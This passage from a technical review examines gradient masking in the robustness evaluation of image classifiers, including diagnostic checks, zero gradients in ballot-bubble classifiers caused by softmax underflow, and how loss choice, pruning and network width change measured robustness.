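But accuracy that falls as the perturbation budget grows is not enough to rule out masking. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, including one that combined many networks using an error-correcting code. Its designers had cited its falling accuracy as crucial evidence against masking. Yet it labelled nearly 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image the same mid-grey, so a classifier must give them all the same label, which is right for only about 10% of a balanced ten-class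 test set.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. The defence passed each network's output through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, and then took a logarithm before the softmax. The attack's cross-entropy loss added another logarithm, which made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary steps and switched to a Carlini-Wagner loss, which brought robust accuracy below 20% at a budget of 0.031, compared with the 57% the designers had reported. It fell below 5% when they targeted every wrong class in turn, used five restarts and kept any adversarial example found during the attack.

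**An unbounded attack should always succeed**, because an attacker with no limit on how much they change an image can replace it with one from another class. The ballot ResNet-20 failed this test. Passing shows only that the attack eventually succeeds, so it is little evidence against masking that hides adversarial examples close to the image.

**Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks.** If FGSM does better than PGD, PGD has probably become stuck at a local peak of the loss. Gradients can still be masked when PGD does better. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 71.0% of unmodified images, 88.5% under FGSM at 16/255, and none under PGD, so FGSM was making images easier to classify. Both attacks can also be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues examined another ensemble defence on which iterative attacks had beaten FGSM, but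 those attacks had run for only ten steps and probably hadn't converged.

**White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks.** A black-box attacker can only query the classifier, or make adversarial examples on another network and hope they transfer. A white-box attacker can do the same and has more information. This test needs a strong black-box attack. The original comparison for k-winners-take-all, a defence in which each layer keeps only its k largest values, relied on transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best of these typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. The defence's claimed robust accuracy was 13.1% for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step reduced these figures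 to 0% and 0.16%.

**Random search should not find adversarial examples that gradients miss.** An image has thousands of pixel values, and a random change rarely lines up with the few directions that affect the classifier's answer. If random changes succeed where gradients fail, masking is only one possible reason. Tramèr and colleagues brought one digit classifier's accuracy below 50% with a few thousand random tries per image, but that classifier made random choices. It mislabelled an unmodified image 5% to 10% of the time, so submitting the same image repeatedly would eventually have produced an error too.

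A defence can pass nearly all five tests and still mask its gradients. Naseer and colleagues make this point about Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training that uses label smoothing. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports its robust accuracy at 8/255 as 71.5% under FGSM, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Under PGD, accuracy fell to 61.5% at 16/255 and to zero with no limit on the perturbation size. These results follow the order expected without gradient masking, except that the black-box attack lowered accuracy half a point more than PGD did. But AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks, reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 to 39.0%.

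### Inspecting the gradient

An evaluator can also examine the gradient itself. The easiest check is to count the images whose input gradient is exactly zero, which catches underflow but not a gradient that points the wrong way. Another is to run the attack with random noise in place of the gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) does this for a defence that passes images through a learned compression model. The defence looked about equally robust whether the attack used its gradient or noise, so the gradient gave the attack little useful information.

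A finite-difference check tests whether the computed gradient is correct. The evaluator moves the image a tiny distance in some direction, measures the change in loss and compares it with the change that the gradient predicts. *DRIFT* (2025) uses ten random directions per image and reports mismatches of roughly 0.001 to 0.01 as evidence against masking. If these are absolute differences, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the mismatches are similar in size to the slopes being checked. The median gradient length was 1.67, which implies a typical slope of only about 0.004 in a random direction for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The check also covers only very short distances. Its longest step had an L2 length of 0.01, whereas an L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows changes with an L2 length of about 6 on such an image.

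Changing an attack's loss can test a larger region, but a partial fix may leave most of the masking in place. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence whose largest logit was near 0 and whose other logits were near −200, much like a distilled network's. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered its robust accuracy only from 24% to 18%. In this defence, each class has a fixed point, and an image is assigned to the class whose point is nearest. When Tramèr and colleagues made the attack directly minimise the distance to a wrong class's point, robust accuracy fell below 0.5%.

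Plotting the loss along a line through the image can show why an attack fails. For k-winners-take-all, Tramèr and colleagues saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even when the image changed by no more than 0.1%. The gradient was valid on each flat stretch but gave no information about the next jump. Such a plot covers one or two directions out of thousands, so a smooth curve can't rule out masking in other directions.

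Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these checks into six automatic alarms:

1. The input gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
2. The loss changes by 10% or more on average when the image moves randomly by a tiny distance.
3. The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that the classifier labels correctly.
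4. The best loss is still improving noticeably during the last ten steps.
5. An adversarial example fools the simplified model used to compute the gradient, but not the real one.
6. An unbounded attack fails.

The third alarm detects a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. They stress that even if none of the six alarms goes off, the classifier may not be robust. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, no single procedure yet covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

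### Masking from a brief bout of training

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced strong gradient masking in networks with no obvious obstacle to gradients. They froze a trained classifier's weights and placed a small denoising network in front of it. This front end was fully differentiable and had a skip connection, which normally helps gradients pass through. They trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the training data, with a very low learning rate of around 10⁻⁶.

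The table shows accuracy in per cent on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, with 99% confidence intervals of up to five points either way. ViT is a vision transformer. FAB-T is another gradient attack from AutoAttack, and SQUARE is AutoAttack's black-box attack. "Estimated PGD" estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and "bypass PGD" uses the gradient of the classifier without its front end.

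| Network | No attack | PGD | APGD and FAB-T | SQUARE | Estimated PGD | Bypass PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | – | 1 | 3 | – |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| ViT | 97 | 0 | – | 1 | 10 | – |
| ViT with front end | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The front end barely changed the images, so bypass PGD could still use the classifier's own gradient effectively, and it succeeded on nearly every image. Clean accuracy stayed the same, even though the ResNet-18's apparent robustness rose by 88 points.

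Several of the tests would have detected this. Black-box attacks did far better than gradient attacks, and accuracy did not reach zero even at the maximum budget of 1. By contrast, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end kept 42% of its labels under ordinary PGD and 53% under estimated PGD, so ordinary PGD was the stronger attack, as expected.

Counting zero gradients would not have revealed the masking. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients of a ResNet-152 and found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10% to 30% of the values were below 0.01 in size, with or without the front end. However, the front end made the extreme values 10 to 100 times larger.

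Randomness can also make the black-box test miss a masked gradient. Boytsov and colleagues combined three networks with front ends and picked one at random for each query. When the underlying classifiers had been trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 92.4% under gradient attacks, and adding the black-box attack SQUARE lowered it only to 90.8%. Adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced it to 18.2%.

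### Masking from private training

Differentially private training limits how much a network can reveal about any one training example. It clips each example's contribution to the weight updates to a maximum length C and adds random noise, whose strength depends on a setting σ. Earlier researchers had found settings that also seemed to improve robustness. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) repeated the experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with two small convolutional networks, one following the LeNet design and one custom.

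In the custom network trained privately with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The LeNet showed no such plateau. Boenisch and colleagues then ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Within an L2 distance of 1, it fooled the custom network on 98.3% of images at σ = 2, compared with 19.1% for the same design trained without privacy. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an L2 distance of only 0.29, against 1.20 for the non-private network. Private training had therefore made the network much easier to fool, even though it appeared more robust under PGD.

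They also chose three settings to produce masking while keeping accuracy fairly high. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image, so these networks passed the unbounded test. But the attack needed distances of 1.34 to 1.82, which made the networks look more robust than the non-private one. The Boundary Attack reversed the ranking, with success rates of 81% to 95% within a distance of 1. Most of the gradient values inside the three networks were zero and the rest were extremely large, so checking only the average gradient size could miss this kind of masking.

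### Measuring masking on a scale

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* tests five metrics that might replace a yes-or-no verdict:

- The gradient norm is the average L2 length of the input gradient.
- FGSM-PGD cosine similarity compares the directions of the changes that the two attacks make. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- PGD collinearity is the average cosine similarity between PGD's total change after one step and after the next.
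- Linearisation error measures how far a logit departs from a straight-line prediction when the image changes.
- Robustness information compares the gradient direction at the image with that at a nearby point on the decision boundary.

The two cosine measures worked best and robustness information worst. The table gives FGSM-PGD similarity and accuracy in per cent for some of the CIFAR-10 networks, all at 8/255. The percentages come in steps of 0.5, which suggests a sample of about 200 images.

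| ResNet-18 or published defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 20 epochs | 81.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.29 |
| No defence, 100 epochs | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| Trained on PGD examples, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM examples, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 |

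Low similarity distinguishes the network trained on FGSM examples from the one trained on PGD examples. But the undefended network trained for 100 epochs scored just as low, and PGD fooled it completely. A low score therefore means that one long step along the initial gradient is unreliable, but an iterative attack may still succeed. The more accurate of the two undefended networks resisted FGSM much better than the other, but resisted PGD no better.

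The ranking of the metrics is also partly circular, because it depends on how well each metric tracks the gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under a stronger attack. This favours a metric that compares FGSM with PGD. If masking misdirects both attacks in the same way, their directions may agree, and the masked network will score like a robust one. Scores also depend on the architecture, so an evaluator needs a robust network with the same architecture for comparison.

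A small gradient norm does not by itself show that a classifier's gradients are masked. The undefended ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs labelled all the training images correctly, and its average gradient norm on them was 0.0007, about a hundred times smaller than on test images. PGD still fooled the network on every training image.

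## Do small, accurate networks trained without a defence hide their gradients?

Most of the masked networks described so far had either a defence, an added front end or an unusual training method. The ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues trained had none of these, yet attacks on some computed a gradient of exactly zero. The team compared six designs, so their results also show how much apparent robustness remains when the attack uses a better loss.

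### Six classifiers for ballot bubbles

Mahmood and colleagues trained each design on two greyscale datasets of ballot bubbles labelled by an optical scanner. Gray-B contains 35,429 blank and 7,250 filled bubbles, all clear cases. Gray-C adds 423,703 "swatches", artificial marks made of random noise and meant to fall close to the scanner's threshold between blank and filled.

The smallest classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. SimpleCNN has three convolutional layers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are deeper convolutional networks, and Twins and CaiT are vision transformers. The table gives percentage clean accuracy on validation images, first for clear bubbles only and then for bubbles and swatches together.

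| Classifier | Parameters | Gray-B training: clear / with swatches | Gray-C training: clear / with swatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 2,001 | 100.00 / 78.88 | 91.71 / 59.53 |
| SimpleCNN | 28,818 | 99.99 / 77.79 | 100.00 / 91.70 |
| ResNet-20 | 568,033 | 99.98 / 78.56 | 99.99 / 90.87 |
| VGG-16 | 14,723,010 | 100.00 / 78.59 | 99.99 / 93.00 |
| Twins | 56,067,880 | 100.00 / 78.52 | 100.00 / 93.57 |
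| CaiT | 56,730,626 | 100.00 / 78.62 | 99.95 / 91.98 |

The classifiers trained on Gray-B are nearly perfect only on an easy task, and they get more than a fifth of the images wrong when the test includes swatches. All the attacks used to measure robust accuracy started from clear bubbles that the classifier had labelled correctly, 500 blank and 500 filled.

### Counting zero gradients

The team looked for zero gradients by running 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on the SVM, SimpleCNN and ResNet-20. They recorded a zero gradient at any step where every component of the input gradient was exactly 0.0.

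The table gives the number of bubbles whose gradient is zero at the first step. The last column shows robust accuracy under a separate attack, APGD with the cross-entropy loss and a budget of 255/255, which in effect puts no limit on the change.

| Classifier | Filled, out of 500 | Blank, out of 500 | Share of all 1,000 | Robust accuracy at 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Gray-B | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
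| SimpleCNN, Gray-B | 500 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | 500 | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| SVM, Gray-C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | 498 | 0 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | 23 | 156 | 17.9% | 64.4% |

In the first five rows, the share of zero gradients almost exactly matches the share of images still classified correctly after an unlimited attack. The simplest explanation is that the attack succeeded wherever it had a gradient and left the other images unchanged. The sixth row fits this explanation under ordinary PGD, which left 16.6% of ResNet-20's labels correct at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255. Under APGD, however, the share of correct labels rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grew. APGD takes larger first steps when the budget is larger, so it may have moved some images into regions where the gradient was zero again, though nobody has tested this.

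Clean accuracy can't explain which classifiers had zero gradients. The SVM trained on Gray-B labelled every clear validation bubble correctly, yet it never produced a zero gradient. Its average confidence during the attack was 99.4% on filled bubbles and 87.4% on blank ones, whereas ResNet-20's was 100% on both to the precision reported. The SVM's confidence depends partly on how the team set up the attack. An SVM has a single output p, so the team gave it two logits, p and 1 − p, which keeps the margin small unless p is large.

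ResNet-20 also shows that the same design can have very different gradients at nearly the same accuracy. Its accuracy on clear bubbles was 99.98% after training on Gray-B and 99.99% after training on Gray-C, but the number of zero gradients fell from 1,000 to 179. The team changed the learning rate, dropout and number of epochs as well as the data, so any of these could be the cause. The network trained on Gray-B was overconfident even about ambiguous images, with zero gradients for 996 of the 1,000 swatches tested.

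### Two images, two sets of logits

Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to the final softmax by working through two swatches by hand. The images look alike, and ResNet-20 labelled both as filled. The logits for filled and blank were

Swatch A: (49.218, −48.582)

Swatch B: (18.516, −18.059)

For swatch A, the exponentials of the logits are about 2.37 × 10²¹ and 7.96 × 10⁻²². Adding the second to the first changes nothing in computer arithmetic, so the probability of "filled" comes out as exactly 1. The probability of "blank" is the second number divided by the first, about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which the team reports as underflowing to zero. The error signal is then

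(1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0)

so every pixel's gradient is zero too.

For swatch B, the exponentials are about 1.10 × 10⁸ and 1.44 × 10⁻⁸, and the probability of "blank" is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A 32-bit number can store this, so the gradient is not zero. The correct class's term would still round to zero, but the rest of the gradient probably points the right way, because the two logits change by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. Between swatches B and A, the filled logit rises by 30.7 and the blank logit falls by 30.5.

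The explanation for swatch A holds only if the hardware or software replaces denormal numbers with zero. The swatch's margin of 97.8 is below the 32-bit underflow threshold of about 103.3, so the probability would otherwise stay above zero. The team did not test 64-bit models, in which swatch A would have a usable gradient.

### Changing the loss

The team then attacked all six designs with APGD, using first the cross-entropy loss and then their two-class version of the DLR loss. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with cross-entropy before the slash and DLR after it.

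| Classifier | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gray-B** | | | | | | |
| SVM | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 13.8 / 13.8 | 0 / 0 |
| SimpleCNN | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 58.4 | 50.0 / 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.5 | 100 / 92.1 | 100 / 50.0 | 100 / 0 |
| VGG-16 | 98.4 / 98.4 | 13.4 / 13.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
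| Twins | 97.9 / 97.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 | 30.3 / 28.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CaiT | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.1 / 99.1 | 50.1 / 50.1 | 0 / 0 |
| **Gray-C** | | | | | | |
| SVM | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 49.9 / 49.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SimpleCNN | 100 / 100 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 49.8 / 0 | 49.8 / 0 | 50.0 / 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 16.8 / 0 | 30.4 / 0 | 64.7 / 0 | 64.7 / 0 | 64.5 / 0 | 64.4 / 0 |
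| VGG-16 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 49.2 / 49.5 | 2.0 / 2.3 | 0 / 0 | 45.3 / 0 |
| Twins | 24.3 / 1.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CaiT | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 49.9 / 49.9 | 9.0 / 9.2 | 0 / 0 |

Masking is most severe in the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C, whose apparent robustness came entirely from the attack's use of cross-entropy loss. An attack using that loss leaves 64.4% of the labels correct even when it can change every pixel by any amount, whereas one using DLR loss flips every label with a budget of 4/255.

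Cross-entropy and DLR give close robust accuracies on the SVM and CaiT, the smallest and largest classifiers. They differ most on SimpleCNN and ResNet-20, and less on VGG-16 at 255/255 and Twins at 4/255. With DLR, robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows and always reaches zero at 255/255, so DLR passes two checks for gradient masking that cross-entropy failed.

One result doesn't fit the zero-gradient explanation. FGSM with the cross-entropy loss lowered the robust accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B to 92.4% at 32/255, 50.0% at 64/255 and zero at 255/255, almost the same as APGD with DLR. All 1,000 gradients had been zero on that network, so FGSM should have returned every image unchanged. PGD and a variant with momentum left robust accuracy at 100% at every perturbation size. Mahmood and colleagues note the exception but don't explain it. The FGSM run must have had a usable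 gradient, perhaps because its code computed the loss differently.

### Why 50% can mean that one class has fallen

Scores of almost exactly 50% appear throughout the table. Half of the test images are blank and half are filled, so a classifier scores 50% if the attack makes it misclassify every image of one class and none of the other.

The team checked this by attacking 500 blank bubbles separately, using DLR on the classifiers trained on Gray-C. At 16/255, all six classifiers mislabelled every blank bubble. The SVM, SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and CaiT still scored about 50% overall at that budget because they labelled nearly all the filled bubbles correctly. The decision boundary is evidently closer to blank bubbles than to filled ones. A robust accuracy of 50% here is a complete failure for anyone who mainly needs to avoid reading blank bubbles as filled.

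Robust accuracy can stay near 50% because one class is too far from the decision boundary to flip or because gradient masking stops the attack, and SimpleCNN trained on Gray-C shows both. At 16/255, the cross-entropy and DLR losses both give 50.0% because the filled bubbles are too far from the boundary. At 32/255, DLR flips the filled bubbles too and robust accuracy drops to zero, but with cross-entropy it stays at 49.8%, probably because 498 of the 500 filled bubbles had a zero gradient and the attack never moved them. Reporting accuracy for each class shows which class survives, but an evaluator still needs a second loss to find out why.

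### What masking does not explain

Several classifiers trained on Gray-B still resist plainly visible perturbations after the change of loss. At 32/255, the attack changes no labels for SimpleCNN or the SVM, and it leaves 99.1% of labels unchanged for CaiT and 92.1% for ResNet-20. VGG-16 and Twins are just as accurate on clear bubbles, but at 16/255 the attack changes every label for VGG-16 and leaves only 28.2% unchanged for Twins.

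The SVM's logits are linear functions of the pixels, so the gradient has the same signs everywhere, and the strongest possible attack is to move each pixel by the full budget in the direction given by the gradient's sign. If that attack fails, every other attack within the budget fails too. The SVM's 100% at 32/255 is therefore its true robustness on the 1,000 images tested, not just an upper bound.

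The result also shows that every blank bubble in the test differs from every filled one by more than 64/255 in at least one pixel, which leaves room for a boundary that small changes cannot reach. If a blank and a filled bubble differed by no more than 64/255 at every pixel, the image halfway between them would be within 32/255 of both, and the SVM would have to label it both blank and filled.

SimpleCNN may be robust for the same reason, but this is only an inference. Gray-B has no images between the two classes, so training on it doesn't force the boundary close to either one. Yet VGG-16 and Twins learned from the same images and ended up with boundaries close to them. Class separation therefore makes robustness possible but doesn't guarantee it. Whether a network is robust must also depend on something else, and architecture, optimiser and input processing all differ between these classifiers.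 Twins, for example, first enlarges each image to 224 by 224 pixels.

Gray-C includes swatches that fill the gap between the classes, and the results of training on it support the role of separation. Mahmood and colleagues argue that learning to label the swatches moves the boundary and makes attacks easier. At 32/255, SimpleCNN's robust accuracy under DLR is 100% after training on Gray-B and zero after training on Gray-C. ResNet-20's falls from 100% to zero even at 4/255. Both networks are as accurate on clear bubbles as they were when trained on Gray-B. VGG-16's robust accuracy instead rises from 13.7% to 100% at 8/255. They suggest that its architecture may be responsible, but did not test this.

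### Was this the first case without a defence?

Mahmood and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to observe zero gradients in classifiers without a defence. Two papers from 2020 contradict this. Lee and Chandrakasan had already found gradient masking from near-zero losses in conventionally trained networks, and Gupta and Ajanthan had found it in binary networks, which use low-precision weights to save memory and computing time rather than to resist attacks. Carlini and Wagner had described zero gradients even earlier, in 2016, but those came from a defence.

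The ballot study adds a more extreme case, the ResNet-20 whose predicted labels all stayed the same under unlimited attacks. It also gives a worked example with logits that helps explain why.

### Retraining the classifiers

The extreme case did not recur when an overlapping team trained a new ResNet-20. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) replaced the noise swatches with synthetic pen rests, ticks, crosses and scribbles. They trained an SVM, ResNet-20, VGG-16 and CaiT, once on clear bubbles only and once on the combined data. APGD with cross-entropy at 255/255 reduced the accuracy of both versions of ResNet-20 to zero, so their gradients were usable.

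The original ResNet-20 was trained with the Adam optimiser and no weight decay. The new one used stochastic gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.0001. Weight decay tends to keep confidence down, so this change is consistent with the explanation based on large logits. But the data, dropout and number of epochs also changed, and no experiment varied these factors one at a time.

The only classifier that Kamal and colleagues report as surviving the unlimited cross-entropy attack was the largest, CaiT trained on the combined data. It kept 1.7% of its labels, even after extensive tuning of the attack. In the earlier study, CaiT kept none. The new version trained for 200 epochs instead of 20, but also on different data. Gradient masking on this small scale evidently occurs in large networks too.

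The new classifiers trained on clear bubbles all had 100% clean accuracy on such bubbles, but their robust accuracy under DLR again varied widely. The SVM and CaiT kept every label at 32/255. ResNet-20 kept 49.3% of its labels at 8/255 and none at 32/255, whereas the old ResNet-20 had kept 92.1% at 32/255. Either the new training put the boundary much closer to the images, or DLR had also overestimated the old network's robustness. In the L2 norm, the SVM kept 99.1% of its labels at a budget of 5, while VGG-16 lost all of its labels at a budget of 1.

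Attacks that use no gradients provide a further check. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, ran two of them on classifiers trained on the combined data with largely the same settings. The Square attack tries random changes and keeps those that narrow the gap between the class probabilities. ADBA uses only the predicted label and searches for the direction of the nearest decision boundary. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for the DLR attack by Kamal and colleagues, then Square, then ADBA.

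| Classifier | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 40.4 / 49.2 / 55.6 | 0.2 / 18.4 / 49.2 | 0 / 0.4 / 27.0 |
| VGG-16 | 91.4 / 99.4 / 100 | 25.7 / 50.0 / 73.4 | 0 / 49.6 / 49.8 |
| CaiT | 98.3 / 98.4 / 98.4 | 50.1 / 50.2 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 49.4 |

The gradient attack is the strongest or nearly the strongest in every comparison, as expected if DLR's gradients are usable. Its largest shortfall is 0.6 points on CaiT, or three of the 500 images in the black-box test. Three very different attacks on CaiT agree to within a point at every budget, so its scores probably reflect real distances to the decision boundary.

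Gradient-free attacks can fail too. Acharya and colleagues also tested a version of VGG-16 that explains its decisions by comparing parts of an image with learned prototypes. At 255/255, 49.0% of the network's labels were still correct under Square, but none were under ADBA. One possible cause is overconfidence. If the reported probabilities are always 1 and 0, random changes to the image don't alter them, so Square has nothing to guide its search. ADBA doesn't use the probabilities, so it avoids this problem.

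Kaleel Mahmood co-authored both follow-ups, so neither is an independent replication. Neither tested SimpleCNN, and the black-box attacks were not run on any network trained only on clear bubbles. SimpleCNN's perfect score at 32/255 therefore still comes from only one kind of gradient attack.

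## Are small networks harder to attack than large ones?

In the ballot study, gradient masking was most severe in two of the smaller networks, with about 29,000 and 568,000 parameters. Most earlier research had instead suggested that large networks are harder to attack.

### Capacity and adversarial training

That belief owes much to Mądry and colleagues, who compared networks of different sizes in 2017. They also set out the form of adversarial training that most later work uses. Ordinary training lowers the loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training lowers the loss that remains after an attack has done its worst:

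min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the change to the image, and E is the average over the training data. Each training step uses PGD to attack the current batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. The next batch needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed.

Mądry and colleagues argued that a classifier needs a larger network to resist attacks. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images, which are single points. A robust one has to give the same label to every point in the box of allowed changes around each image, and separating boxes takes a more complicated boundary than separating points.

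Their smallest digit classifier had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units. Such small networks were accurate after ordinary training, but after PGD training at a budget of 0.3, these networks gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10 they compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255, with the narrow network before the slash and the wide one after it.

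| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7 / 95.2 | 27.5 / 32.7 | 0.8 / 3.5 |
| On FGSM examples | 87.4 / 90.3 | 90.9 / 95.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | 79.4 / 87.3 | 51.7 / 56.1 | 43.7 / 45.8 |

The wide network never does worse, but its advantage under PGD is small. With PGD training, widening the network added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. The average loss on attacked training images fell from 1.11 to 0.02, so the wide network had learned to resist attacks on its training images, but little of that resistance carried over to new images.

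With ordinary training, the wide network's advantage was 5.2 points under FGSM and 2.7 under PGD. Both attacks followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so part of the advantage could come from gradient masking.

### Ordinary networks under repaired attacks

Lee and Chandrakasan checked for this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), without a defence or explicit regularisation. They also corrected two faults in the attacks. One was near-zero loss, which they corrected by targeting the second most likely class.

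The second fault comes from ReLU units and max pooling, both common in image classifiers. A ReLU unit outputs zero and passes no gradient back when its input is negative. Max pooling passes a gradient only through the largest value in each small window. An attack can switch units on or off as it changes the image, and the gradient from the original image then no longer matches the active units. In one small network, FGSM at 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling units. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced both functions with smooth approximations when they computed the gradient, as in BPDA.

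The table gives accuracy in per cent at 4/255. "Simple" is a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers.

| Data and network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, loss repaired | FGSM, both repaired | PGD | PGD, both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Simple | 84.75 | 19.50 | 10.79 | 8.74 | 2.55 | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10, Simple with batch normalisation | 87.09 | 28.66 | 9.93 | 6.89 | 6.26 | 0.07 |
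| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 91.65 | 21.90 | 11.34 | 5.94 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28 | 95.42 | 49.74 | 45.46 | 34.30 | 4.06 | 3.69 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 50.32 | 11.32 | 7.44 | 7.44 | 7.94 | 4.22 |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 57.24 | 19.78 | 3.36 | 2.88 | 2.02 | 0.36 |

Repairing the loss in FGSM lowered accuracy under attack most for the CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, by 18.7 points, while the WideResNet-50 lost the largest share of its accuracy, about five sixths. For the SVHN network, the ReLU units were a bigger problem than the loss, and smoothing them alone lowered accuracy by ten points. The repairs had much less room to improve PGD, because even the unrepaired version fooled these networks on most images.

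The repairs also changed the robustness ranking of the three CIFAR-10 networks. Under plain FGSM, the network with batch normalisation looked most robust. After both repairs, the networks with higher clean accuracy scored lower under FGSM, although the three scores were within three points of each other.

### Width and pruning

Lee and Chandrakasan tested the effect of size directly by training the Simple network on CIFAR-10 at several widths with the same weight decay. Based on the layer sizes they list, the narrowest version has about 137,000 parameters and the version 16 times wider has about 35 million. Under PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0, the wide network kept 10.14 points more accuracy than the narrow one. Under the repaired attack, the gap was 0.41 points.

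This correction was the largest, but the other attacks also generally overstated the benefit of width on CIFAR-10. The two VGG designs on TinyImageNet followed the same pattern, while the WideResNet-50 showed no clear effect of width in the first place. On SVHN, larger networks often did worse under attack, and repairing the attack could widen the gap between sizes.

The gap of 0.41 points doesn't prove that the two networks' decision boundaries are equally close to the images, because a budget of 1.0 is very large for this design. At four times the narrowest width, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network on every image, at an average L2 distance of 0.188 without weight decay and 0.214 with it. A budget about five times that distance is enough to fool the network on almost every image, and the repaired PGD left only 0.03% of labels unchanged in the version without weight decay. If other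 widths behave similarly, a good attack brings that percentage close to zero for all of them, and only a smaller budget could show a real difference between them.

Lee and Chandrakasan also started from a large network and shrank it. They trained a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, then repeatedly deleted the quarter of its remaining convolutional weights closest to zero and trained it for ten more epochs. After nine rounds, 7.5% of the convolutional weights remained.

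Without weight decay, pruning lowered accuracy under the ordinary L2 PGD attack by more than 25 points. Under the repaired attack, accuracy fell by less than one point, about as much as clean accuracy did. Most of the full network's apparent robustness had come from near-zero losses, which pruning eliminated. With weight decay, pruning raised accuracy by 3.5 points under the ordinary attack but by less than 0.4 points under the repaired one. An evaluator using only the ordinary attack could therefore conclude that pruning hurts robustness or that it helps, depending on whether the network was trained with weight decay.

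### Why the wide networks hid more

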